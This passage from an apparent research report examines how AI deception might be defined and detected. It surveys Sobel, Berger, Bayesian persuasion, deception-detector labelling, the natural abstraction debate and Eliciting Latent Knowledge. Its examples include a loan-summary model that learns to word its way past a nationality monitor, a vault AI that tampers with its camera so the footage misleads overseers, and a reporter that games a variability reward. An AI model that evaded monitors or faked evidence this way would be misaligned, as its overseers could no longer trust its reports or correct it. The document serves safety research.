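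Suppose the buyer initially thinks the chance of a serious crack is 10 per cent. The negotiator's remarks about the roof and the tenants lower this to 4 per cent. Silence would have left it at 10, and handing over the engineer's report would have raised it to nearly 100. On Sobel's definition, the remarks are deceptive and silence would be too, because the negotiator could have handed over the report. He also considers a definition that uses the hearer's earlier beliefs as the baseline, under which only the remarks are deceptive. He prefers his own, and points out that the US Federal Trade Commission also accepts that omitting information can be deceptive.

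A lie doesn't have to deceive anyone. If every referee calls every candidate outstanding, employers learn to discount the word and may end up with accurate beliefs. Deceiving someone doesn't have to harm her either, as when a doctor keeps the details of a terminal diagnosis from a patient who is better off without them. *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2024) replaces the single definition of deception with a family of definitions, each matched to a class of preferences for which deceiving a person and harming her coincide. An AI that did the same would have refined our concept of deceit.

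### Two definitions meant for machines

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a paper by Ward and other co-authors. It refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. A speaker then deceives a hearer about a statement if three conditions hold:

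1. The speaker intentionally causes the hearer's decision.
2. The hearer believes the statement, and it is false.
3. The speaker doesn't believe the statement.

Their example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and can defend its position or retreat. The enemy sees what the army does and wants to attack only a weak one. The army scores 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. A weak army that retreats reveals its weakness, so it is attacked and scores only 1. If it defends, the enemy leaves it alone and it scores 2. Weak armies therefore defend too, and the enemy never attacks an army that defends, because it knows that nine in ten armies are strong. All three conditions hold when the army is weak, since the enemy acts as though it had seen a strong army, and so has a false belief, and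 the army defended in order to prevent an attack.

Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, thinks that definitions of this general kind include too much. He discusses other behavioural definitions, and complains that they cover simple and fairly harmless cases and say little about what to look for inside a system. His own definition uses *g-beliefs* and *g-desires*, which are any states that guide behaviour in the way beliefs and desires do. He allows that even a thermostat has them, with extremely limited content. In these terms, a system strategically deceives someone if:

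1. Its behaviour causes her to believe something false, or prevents her from coming to believe the truth.
2. The system itself believes the truth.
3. The behaviour results, in the normal way, from the system's wanting her to have the false belief (or to miss the truth) and believing that the behaviour will bring this about.

The last condition excludes the seller who emailed the wrong report.

The two definitions differ on a salesman who neither knows nor cares whether the building is sound and says whatever will close the sale. He doesn't believe what he says, which meets Sahbane and colleagues' third condition. But he doesn't believe the opposite either, so he isn't strategically deceiving anyone on Berger's definition.

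They also differ on what the speaker has to be aiming at. Suppose the buyer already thinks the building is sound because a previous owner told her so, and the negotiator gets her signature by cutting the price. The negotiator has intentionally caused her decision, she has a false belief that affects it, and the negotiator doesn't share that belief, so the price cut is deceptive under the behavioural definition as restated. It isn't deceptive under Berger's definition, because it neither gave her the belief nor kept her from losing it. I think Berger's definition is closer to ordinary usage, although whether the negotiator's silence about the crack is deceptive is a separate question.

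A machine that predicted signatures directly from words, with no variable for what the buyer believes, could meet the behavioural definition of deceit but not Berger's. The argument about how much computation prediction takes suggests that a capable system would have such a variable. But the variable might hold credences instead of plain beliefs, which makes a large difference in the next example.

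### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask whether someone can persuade a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted, facing a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half.

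The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he finds out the truth in every case, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. His best choice is an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and also flags an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants:

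- All 30 guilty defendants are flagged.
- Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 are flagged and 40 are cleared.

Half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them. If more innocent defendants were flagged, fewer than half of those flagged would be guilty, and she would acquit everyone.

The judge knows how the investigation works and makes no mistake in her reasoning. On average, the investigation moves her towards the truth, raising her credence in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 for guilty defendants and lowering it to an average of about 0.21 for innocent ones. But she gets only 70 verdicts in 100 right, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without listening.

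#### What the definitions imply

Under the traditional definition, a speaker deceives only if he causes a belief that he knows or thinks is false. The judge correctly thinks that a flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, so the prosecutor deceives nobody. The prosecutor also fails Berger's second condition, because he knows no more than the judge about any particular defendant.

The behavioural definition gives a different answer. The judge convicts a flagged defendant just as she would on seeing proof of guilt, and she would acquit on seeing proof of innocence. She therefore counts as believing that he is guilty, which is false for 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. He would choose the same design whatever he privately knew about the defendant, provided the judge still read the results in the same way, so he doesn't count as believing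 that the defendant is guilty. Because the definition treats acting on even odds as a belief, it implies that he deceives the judge in those 30 cases, even though she knows the odds exactly.

On Sobel's definition, whether the prosecutor is deceiving the judge depends on who chooses the message. If he has to report the result once it is in, he has no better message to send and isn't deceiving anyone. But suppose he knows the truth and chooses the words himself, calling every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones "guilty". If the judge expects this, her beliefs and verdicts are the same as before. Sobel still counts this pattern as deceptive, because the prosecutor could have called the innocent defendants innocent. If "guilty" has its usual meaning, he is also lying.

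Different versions of the prosecutor example are easy to confuse. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) has language models play the judge, and its prompt describes a prosecutor who knows all the evidence and may reveal only part of it, though what he reveals is true. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has nothing to hold back, but if this one holds back proof of innocence, he is deceiving the judge in Sobel's sense.

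Some people think that a signal can't deceive anyone who has already allowed for false signals, as the judge has for the false flags. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey has adapted and predators send the signal as often as mates do, the signal no longer indicates whether the sender is a mate or a predator, and the essay asks whether it is still deceptive. By Sobel's definition it is, as long as the predator could have sent another signal that would have made the prey more confident of the truth.

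#### A category that might replace deceit

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor can produce any spread of credences in the judge by choosing a suitable investigation, as long as their average equals her starting credence. Here she ends up at 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and at 0 in the rest, which averages 0.3. The prosecutor only has to pick the spread that gets the most convictions, and he can work that out without distinguishing between lying, misleading and withholding.

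A system that could model its hearers exactly might plan everything it says this way. Its category would be something like "choice of what the hearer can learn", with each choice ranked by what the hearer would then do. This category would include some deceit and much that isn't deceit. It would cover the prosecutor's tests and the negotiator's remarks, but also a teacher's choice of examples and a doctor's decision to break bad news slowly.

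Such a system might not need the concept of a lie. Sobel shows that if messages don't directly affect payoffs and the hearer is rational, swapping the messages leaves the outcomes unchanged, as long as the hearer reinterprets them to match. "Guilty" could mean innocent if everyone expected it to. Knowing whether a message is literally true then doesn't help predict what the hearer will do.

Real people often take words at face value, so a system that predicts them has to represent what a message literally means and whether the hearer will believe it. This gives the system at least part of the distinction between lying and misleading.

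The speaker's knowledge and aims are also hard to leave out. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) stresses that the prosecutor gets his 60 per cent conviction rate only if he can commit to the investigation in advance. If he were free to say anything once he knew the truth, he would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would ignore him and acquit them all. A system that predicts whether she will convict 60 per cent of defendants or none has to represent most of the parts of deceit: whether the person who chooses the message knows the truth, what he wants, and whether he can change the report. A system that has to decide which of its peers to trust needs the same information about them.

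Sahbane and colleagues showed a drawback of using a broader category when they compared two ways of training a speaker not to deceive. One prevented the speaker from influencing the hearer at all during training, and the other rejected any policy that met the behavioural definition of deception. Both worked in the war game. In a second game, the hearer bet on a number that only the speaker could see. The speaker usually gained from a correct bet, but one time in ten it could gain more from a particular wrong bet. The speaker that couldn't influence the hearer learned nothing, because informing the hearer was the only way to score. The other learned to report the number honestly every time. The games are tiny, and their optimal policies are easy to work out by hand, but anyone who wants to prevent deceit without also preventing teaching needs a category narrower than influence.

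A superhuman system has reason to track what speakers know, what they want and what listeners will conclude. It has less reason to combine these into a single category of deceit, unless it has to apply a rule against deceit or predict who people will blame.

### From intentions to algorithms

Even if a system meets one of these definitions, no part of it may be identifiable as the deceit. When we call the negotiator deceptive, we describe it at the *intentional* level, by what it believes and wants. A description at the *algorithmic* level lists the quantities it computes and how it combines them. To detect deceit by examining a system's internals, we need to know how the two descriptions are related, and they could be related in several ways.

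The easiest case would be a *simple correspondence*, in which one internal variable tracks the intentional state. For example, some language models have an internal direction that reliably triggers a refusal, so researchers can replace the description "the model has decided to refuse" with a measurement along that direction. If deceit worked like this, researchers could detect it by measuring one variable.

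Deceit might instead be made up of simpler states that each have a variable. The negotiator would need a model of the building, a model of what the buyer thinks, a record of what it knows, and a goal that lasts through the conversation. Researchers could look for these one at a time. But an honest negotiator needs all of them too, so a detector would have to identify how they work together in deceit.

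*Redundancy* would cause a different problem. A network might store the same fact in three slightly different ways and use one or another depending on how someone phrases the question. A detector that had learned only one of them would miss the others.

The hardest possibility is *tacit representation*, where the behaviour has a clear pattern but no shared cause inside the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates this with a chess program that searches through possible moves and replies. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside and opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can notice the habit and prepare for it. But the program needn't contain anything that stands for discovered attacks, since each one may just be the best move the search found.

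A negotiator could deceive people in the same way. Suppose it searches through thousands of possible conversations for the one most likely to end in a signature. If a building has a crack, the conversations most likely to succeed will tend to be ones that never mention it. Buyers could learn to expect this and would be right to call the negotiator deceitful, but inspecting its internals for a deceit variable would turn up nothing. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a visitor who sees all of a university's campus and then asks where the university is. Looking for the component that does the deceiving might be a similar mistake.

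Smith and colleagues don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but they suggest it could become more relevant if future models reason in internal states instead of words, which might resemble a tree search.

### Why deceit is hard to label

We have to test a deception detector on examples we know to be deceptive or honest before we can trust it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that we don't yet have the examples we need. They are interested in strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, we have to know what the model believes and wants.

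It can be hard to tell a plan from a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. We could get some evidence by watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been planning to get past the monitor, or just have picked up a habit of harsher wording.

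Models also play roles. In one example from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the President asks about a possible breach. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure. It also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was most likely to write such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer. An actor who speaks false lines on stage isn't deceiving the audience, and the model may have been doing something similar.

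In other cases a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to make it drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so it wasn't simply obeying. But when they told it to stop role-playing after a MASK prompt, it almost always went back to being Gemini. If the Qwen prompt really changed Gemini's belief, then "I am Qwen" was an honest statement, even though a researcher might label it a lie because Gemini gives a different answer elsewhere.

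These cases have a common source. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. An animal usually wants food, safety or a mate, so we can infer a good deal about its beliefs from its actions. We are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. In an ordinary conversation its only actions are statements, so we can't catch it doing something that contradicts what it says.

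The obvious workarounds help only partly. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and if one writes that it means to mislead the user, researchers can easily label its answer as deceptive. But a detector tested only on such examples might have learned to recognise the written plan, and might miss a model that doesn't write one. Researchers can also train a model to hold a particular false belief, but then they have to check that it really holds it, which is the original difficulty. Smith and colleagues don't consider these problems insurmountable. They recommend studying models that act in complex settings, where a model's actions can contradict its statements.

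Labelling could be even harder for a system with an alien ontology. We assume there is a fact about whether Gemini believed it was Qwen. But if a system's internal states don't divide into beliefs and desires in anything like our way, some examples may have no correct label.

### What partial correspondences are good for

Researchers could build a lie detector without a complete theory of how intentions arise from algorithms. If they can find where a model represents whether a statement is true, they can compare that with the model's output, even if they can't find its intentions. Even knowing that an intentional state depends on only one half of the network would be useful. Sceptics reply that success with simple facts, such as which country Paris is in, may not extend to claims like "this safeguard is adequate", and that the states most relevant to safety may be the ones without a simple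 correspondence. Both sides could be right, since a detector can catch many lies and still miss the most dangerous ones.

Smith and colleagues discuss a detector of this more modest kind, which would flag any statement the model believes to be false. It would still depend on knowing the model's beliefs, but not its intentions. It would not flag the negotiator's remarks to the buyer, because they were all true. Smith and colleagues suggest that people could ask the model further questions and run the detector on its answers. If asked directly whether the foundations are sound, the negotiator would have to disclose the crack, refuse to answer or say something false. But the buyer had no reason to ask, because the negotiator had already reassured her.

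## Why concepts about minds might diverge more than concepts about objects

Whether a task is easy depends partly on whose mind is doing it, while an electron is the same thing no matter who studies it. If many mental concepts are more like "easy" than "electron", a superhuman system could share our concepts of physics and still classify minds very differently.

The best-known dispute about this is between Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

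### From electrons to effort

In his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to be deadly, Yudkowsky claimed that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use" (quoted in John Wentworth's 2024 *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*). His example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He thought very little inside it would translate into human thinking, even if people could work out what its numbers represent.

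Two years later, in a comment on Wentworth's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he expects an AI system's ontology to match ours best for concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in such a system. He expects a worse match for concepts of action, which are about what one can do with things. For example, a door handle is something to grip only if you have hands. He thinks the largest differences will be in *reflective concepts*, whose boundaries depend on the insides of the mind that uses them.

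Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". People call a proof easy if following it takes little effort, but an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead record how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem. If brute search solved a theorem immediately and analogy barely helped, a person could still ask whether the theorem was easy, but the system would have seven separate measurements and no reason to combine them. Yudkowsky added that "easy to understand" might be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart to it.

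Another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* noted that this is much milder than the 2022 claim, but wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had changed his mind, since people tend to be more careful in conversation than in a manifesto. In the same discussion, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, recalled that Yudkowsky used to be fairly hopeful about matching ontologies and had said that the idea of carbon atoms in a diamond is stable. Diamonds are at the predictive end of Yudkowsky's gradient, so this is at least consistent with his later comment.

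### What makes a concept reflective

We can test whether a concept is reflective by asking whether someone has to consult her own mind to apply it. Yudkowsky thinks most people can't tell when they are doing this, because they treat the concept's boundary as a feature of the world. One commenter lists "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective.

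Marriage depends on human minds, but not on the observer's, even when people dispute whether a couple were married. After a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may say that the couple were never married, while their neighbours say that they were. The priest and the neighbours are applying different rules, and a stranger could learn both sets without consulting her own feelings.

One objection to the whole category is that we can rewrite "easy to understand" as "easy for a human to understand", and humans are part of the environment. An AI could learn what we find easy by watching us, without asking what it would find easy itself, just as we could do with intelligent aliens.

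The objection is right about what a system can learn, but the rewritten concept has a different use from the original. When a mathematician finds an argument easy, she spends less time checking it. An AI can use "easy for a human" to decide what to tell people, but not how to spend its own time. Wentworth largely agrees. In a reply about a year and a half later, he called it obvious that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally as people do. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural category for any mind that predicts humans, though he wasn't confident.

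People also differ in these ways, so another commenter asked whether two random humans would have the same problem. The usual answer is that they would, but much less, because human brains share roughly the same architecture. An AI also has different sensors and means of acting. Where a person thinks about how much willpower a task needs, an AI might track electricity or processor time.

### Why Wentworth treats this as the main difference

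Wentworth compares two people's views of the future to two copies of a program that differ in a single number. That small difference can change almost everything the program computes. He calls such a difference a *delta*, and his best guess is that the delta between him and Yudkowsky is whether the natural abstraction hypothesis holds.

To test this guess, Wentworth assumed the hypothesis was false and worked through the consequences. An AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because its concepts couldn't express what the instructions meant. If it had the goal of keeping humans around, it would keep whatever fitted its own category of "human", and might replace us with something that also fitted but needed fewer resources. Researchers who examined its internals would find only rough correlations that failed in new cases. In such a world, Wentworth would find a 99 per cent chance of doom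 reasonable, which is roughly how he understands Yudkowsky's forecast. If the hypothesis is basically true, most human concepts have a translation of manageable length, and all these methods might work. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right on this point.

Wentworth supposed, as a simplification, that no translation exists, but he takes Yudkowsky to expect a very long one, which people would have to get into the system with great precision. A longer translation is harder to get right. Suppose that a definition consists of separate conditions and that training gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The whole definition would be right about 90 per cent of the time if it had ten conditions, but only about once in 23,000 attempts if it had a thousand.

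Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point a system at what its builders intend. He doubts that it can, even if a short translation exists. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect training to do this either, and that he places his hopes in other techniques, such as finding the part of a system that searches for plans and giving it a new target. So they don't fully agree on where their disagreement lies. Wentworth's 10 to 20 per cent is also an estimate for one premise, not for Yudkowsky's whole forecast.

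### Whether predicting people requires their concepts

People act on their beliefs and values, so representing both should help a system predict what people do. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argues that this holds even for values people profess but don't live by. For example, a man who says he values fitness but never exercises may still buy a gym membership. The commenter adds that people often try, and mostly fail, to explain what they would value if they thought harder. Knowing what they were trying to say would make their words easier to predict, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes students' mistakes easier to predict.

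Another argument is that a system whose ontology had nothing in common with ours couldn't read our physics books, so it would have to repeat centuries of experiments before it could do much. A system that can read them has some grasp of human concepts and can probably extend it to our values. This is a good argument against the 2022 claim, taken literally. It is weaker against the idea that concepts about minds diverge more than concepts about objects, because a book about electrons relies mostly on the concepts that Yudkowsky expects an AI to share.

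Neither argument shows that the system would use these concepts for its own purposes. One sceptic of the natural abstraction hypothesis compares the system to an adult listening to a four-year-old who divides the world into Good people and Evil people, and who would fix a government that does bad things by replacing the Evil people in it with Good ones. The adult can follow this reasoning and predict what the child will say next, but wouldn't run a country by it. The adult has the child's categories as modelled concepts. Similarly, the system might understand exactly what people mean by "appealing" or "deceitful" but plan in other terms.

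The sceptic also expects very capable systems to converge on similar concepts, because they all need much lower prediction error than people achieve. If so, finding similar concepts across these systems would be no evidence that those concepts match ours.

Belief is a partial exception, because the negotiator already uses the concept to predict the buyer. But it can predict her without applying the concept to itself or to other machines. It also doesn't need to classify its own replies as deceitful or honest to forecast how she will react.

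There may also be more than one correct way to describe what people want. Another commenter compares humans facing a superintelligence to a thermostat facing us. We can say that the thermostat wants its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at 20 degrees, and its behaviour fits all three descriptions. When it breaks, we can say that it has changed its mind or that it would like someone to repair it. People provide far better evidence than thermostats do, because they can describe their aims and object when someone gets them wrong. But as in Ella's case, two accounts of a person can match on almost everything she does and still differ on something crucial.

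### When there is no human to predict

Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, imagined an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model includes people and their concepts, but the AI doesn't think with those concepts. It can still hold a conversation by calculating the effects of each sound its loudspeaker could make and choosing the sounds that achieve its goal. It could pass an exam by predicting the physical behaviour of the person who marks it.

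A commenter replied that such a system could work out what any instruction meant by predicting what people would say about it. If its owners asked it to improve their company in ways they would accept, it could predict whether they would accept each plan.

Another commenter pointed out that this works only while there is someone to forecast. If trainers reward the system for matching a philosopher's judgements, it might learn to predict his opinions, but it might instead learn to predict the sound waves in the part of the room where he usually sits, or the contents of the computer memory that holds his books. These all give the same answers during training, but not after he has left the room and someone has wiped the computer. The system may still predict the air or the memory perfectly then, but its predictions would have nothing to do with philosophy. Experimenters would also struggle to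 test for this, because the problem arises when they aren't there.

The first commenter's side argued that a system trained on philosophers' writing would get a lot of practice at reading opinions out of its simulations, and that someone could stay present to supervise it. They also argued that the whole problem looks like an ordinary failure to generalise from training to new cases, which a system with familiar concepts could also suffer.

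That last point is correct. A dog that obeys only when its owner is in the room has failed in much the same way, and we wouldn't attribute that to its ontology. But ontology affects which mistakes are likely. If a system already has a variable for the philosopher's opinions, using it is probably the simplest way to match him. If it has only quantum fields, a patch of air may be as simple to specify as a man. The example is also a deliberate worst case, since no finite system would have enough computing power to simulate a person this way. The argument about how much computation prediction requires suggests that real systems would have some compact way to represent people.

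A realistic system would face the same difficulty. Suppose the negotiator avoids whatever buyers will later call deceit, and it then sells a building to another AI in a deal that no person will ever read. There will be no complaint to predict, so the negotiator has to estimate what a buyer *would* say if she read the transcript. That estimate depends on how much the hypothetical buyer knows about buildings, how long she has to think, and who explains the transcript to her.

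### A reporter that could answer in two ways

The same gap appears even when the question is whether a diamond is still on its pedestal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and another searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences will look good only because they tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the misleading video.

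The researchers would like to ask about this directly, so they add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers and hope that it will also answer honestly about harder ones. But two very different reporters would do well in training:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into ours. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the point with the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
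- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

As Christiano and colleagues put it, the translator gives the answer that people should believe and the simulator gives the one they would believe. If people label a thousand simple scenes correctly, both match every label, so the training scores don't favour either. If people mislabel five of the scenes, the simulator copies the mistakes and still matches all thousand labels, while the translator matches only 995. But in the cases that matter, when the camera shows a false picture, the simulator wrongly reports that the diamond is safe.

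A human simulator needs our concepts only as part of its model of humans. A direct translator needs the system's own variables to determine ours, and the natural latent theorems guarantee this only under certain conditions. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

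Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond partly to avoid philosophical trouble, since its location is a fact about the outside world, unlike what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". A reporter for deceit would be harder to train, because people can label few cases with confidence. If asked whether the negotiator had deceived the buyer, a human simulator would report what an inspector would conclude from the transcript. It would answer no if the inspector had never seen the engineer's report.

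None of this shows that real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail.

Later proposals have a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example with changes in the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn that reward without becoming honest. Suppose a video leaves people 90 per cent sure that the diamond is there. The reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of randomness and answer "stolen" one time in ten. Its answers would vary, but not according to whether the diamond was there. Where simulating a human is much simpler than translating, this trick is simpler too, so training might well produce it. Variability is therefore not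 a sufficient test of honesty, though this doesn't rule out other methods.

### Minds that share our ways of thinking, and minds that don't

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, asks whether people could understand an AI. Human ability comes from many sources, most of which nobody can yet describe. He argues that there is a problem whether or not an AI of roughly human ability shares most of these sources.

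If the AI shares human concepts about minds, people have a good chance of understanding it, but its abilities could grow very fast. Engineers could copy a brilliant scientist's most productive habits of thought into ten thousand minds. If the AI doesn't share these concepts, people lose their usual way of understanding other minds, which is to find a counterpart in their own. You know why someone reaches for a coffee cup because cups play much the same role in your life. Without a counterpart, you can only learn patterns in what the AI does, and those patterns may not hold when it starts using its abilities in new ways.

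Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that real systems could lie anywhere between these extremes and that his reasoning might be wrong. The second half of the dilemma also depends on who is right in the dispute between Yudkowsky and Wentworth. It assumes that a mind with unfamiliar sources of ability will have unfamiliar concepts, but under the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different learners will arrive at the same concepts. Someone who accepts the hypothesis can therefore accept the first half and reject much of the second.

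He also allows an exception for areas such as law, negotiation and proof, where the task may constrain behaviour regardless of what produces that behaviour. A negotiator that wants others to rely on its promises has to act as if it were committed to them, even if nothing inside it resembles human resolve.

### How reflective belief, intention and deceit are

Belief is mostly not a reflective concept, because an observer can tell whether the buyer thinks the building is sound from what she has heard and what she does, without consulting itself. But the limits of what we count as her beliefs depend partly on which inferences we find easy. People assume that others believe the obvious consequences of what they have read. If the buyer reads of diagonal cracks at three of the piles, we say she believes the foundations are damaged, because we find that step easy. We wouldn't say she believes every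 conclusion an engineer could draw from the same page in a week.

A machine could learn where people stop working out the consequences of what they know, but it might have no such stopping point itself. It might distinguish what it has stored, what it can work out in a millisecond and what it can work out in an hour, and have no reason to call any one of these its beliefs. So it is much more likely to keep the concept of belief for describing people than for describing itself.

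Intention is nearer the middle of Yudkowsky's gradient because it is a concept of action. Its purpose component isn't very reflective, since we can test what Bob wanted from the fire without consulting our own minds. Commitment is more reflective, because people stop reconsidering a plan partly to save effort, and a machine may not need to save effort. Benson-Tilsen warns that even very abstract assumptions about how a mind plans, such as the assumption that it refines a promising outline, may come from knowing only human minds.

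Some parts of deceit depend more than others on the observer's own mind. Whether the buyer had a false belief, and whether the negotiator chose its words to cause it, are facts about the buyer and the negotiator. Whether the remarks were misleading depends on what listeners naturally infer, which is a fact about human minds but not about the observer's, as with marriage. How much the buyer was entitled to know depends most on the observer. People often judge this by imagining how they would feel if they found out what had been withheld, which is how they distinguish a doctor's tactful pause from a seller's silence about a crack. A machine might predict their verdicts perfectly without using that distinction itself.

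But a concept that people apply by reflection might still track something simpler. Wentworth suggests this about corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it. Yudkowsky explains corrigibility by having an AI imagine that it is building another AI and might make mistakes, then ask how it would want that other AI to behave. Wentworth replies that people may be able to describe the behaviour without this imagining.

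Perhaps deceit has a simpler description too. For example, a seller might count as deceiving a buyer if he keeps quiet about something he knows and she would have refused the deal had she known it. A machine with no sense of betrayal could apply that test, and it would correctly classify keeping quiet about a crack as deceit. But the test also counts a seller as deceiving a buyer whenever he doesn't reveal the lowest price he would accept, which most people consider ordinary bargaining. Had she known that price, she would have refused to pay more.

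## What present AI systems show

Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree about AI systems more capable than any researchers have examined closely. But researchers can look inside existing networks for early signs of who is right.

### Whether different networks group things alike

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation* of that input. One network may use a thousand numbers and another four thousand, in no common order, so researchers can't match them directly. Instead, they compare which inputs have similar representations in each network.

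Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They tested this by giving Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For a picture of a lighthouse, for example, they would list the ten pictures that a vision model places closest to it and the ten captions that a language model places closest to its caption. If three of those pictures match captions on the other list, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The average score over all the items is called *mutual nearest-neighbour* agreement.

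The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models, even though it had learned only from text. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, which leaves general-purpose systems less room to differ. Vision models that had learned from captions resembled the language models most, but the resemblance weakened after further training on the narrow task of classifying images, which fits the critics' claim that abstractions depend on goals.

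#### What the critics found

Later work has weakened the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the width and depth of large networks raise similarity scores even when the networks share nothing. Wide networks, which use more numbers to represent each input, look alike by chance when the test has few items. Deep networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so comparing a 30-layer network with a 40-layer one gives 1,200 chances of a lucky match.

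Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then repeating the whole comparison many times. They set the zero point at a score that only about one shuffle in twenty exceeds. If shuffled captions reach 0.40 and the real ones score 0.52, for instance, the corrected score is

(0.52 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.20.

One study applied a correction to similarity scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' complete tables of similarities between items. Before the correction, CKA scores rose closely with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86, but afterwards the correlation was only 0.45. For nearest-neighbour agreement, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore matched vision models more closely on which items are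 neighbours, but the trend was weaker for how far apart the items are.

This seemed to show that only small-scale structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measures differed in more than scale, because the small-scale one ignored distances and the large-scale ones used them. The paper introduces a large-scale measure that ignores distances too. For each network, it joins all the items into one tree with the shortest total length of links, then counts how many links two networks share. More capable networks agreed more on this measure as well. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, agreement weakened at both scales and the upward trend flattened.

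If this holds for concepts, two systems might represent the same cases as similar and still draw a concept's boundary in different places. For example, both could group the negotiator's remark about the roof with other half-truths, while only one classified half-truths as deceit.

Other critics doubt that the agreement concerns the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It found that the models converge mostly in how they process their input, and most strongly on hard problems that they get wrong. Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on the similarity measure CKA, so some of the similarity comes from shared design. The paper compares the convergence in input processing to mammals, whose early visual areas are much alike while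 the systems they use for planning and movement differ greatly between species. This pattern resembles Yudkowsky's gradient from concepts of prediction to concepts of action. However, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has tested the hypothesis on networks that predict the effects of actions.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about. An internal state that is active for every lie in a test might represent lying, or lying and nervous speech together, and the score is consistent with both.

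Experiments on whether AI systems develop similar representations have mostly used photographs, videos and their captions, which are about objects much more than about what anyone believes. The results give moderate support to the view that systems come to represent objects in similar ways. For this report, the main gap is the lack of similar evidence about belief, intention and deceit. The experiments also can't show whether a system uses a category in its plans, because they compare representations without changing them to see whether the plans change.

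### Beliefs inside language models

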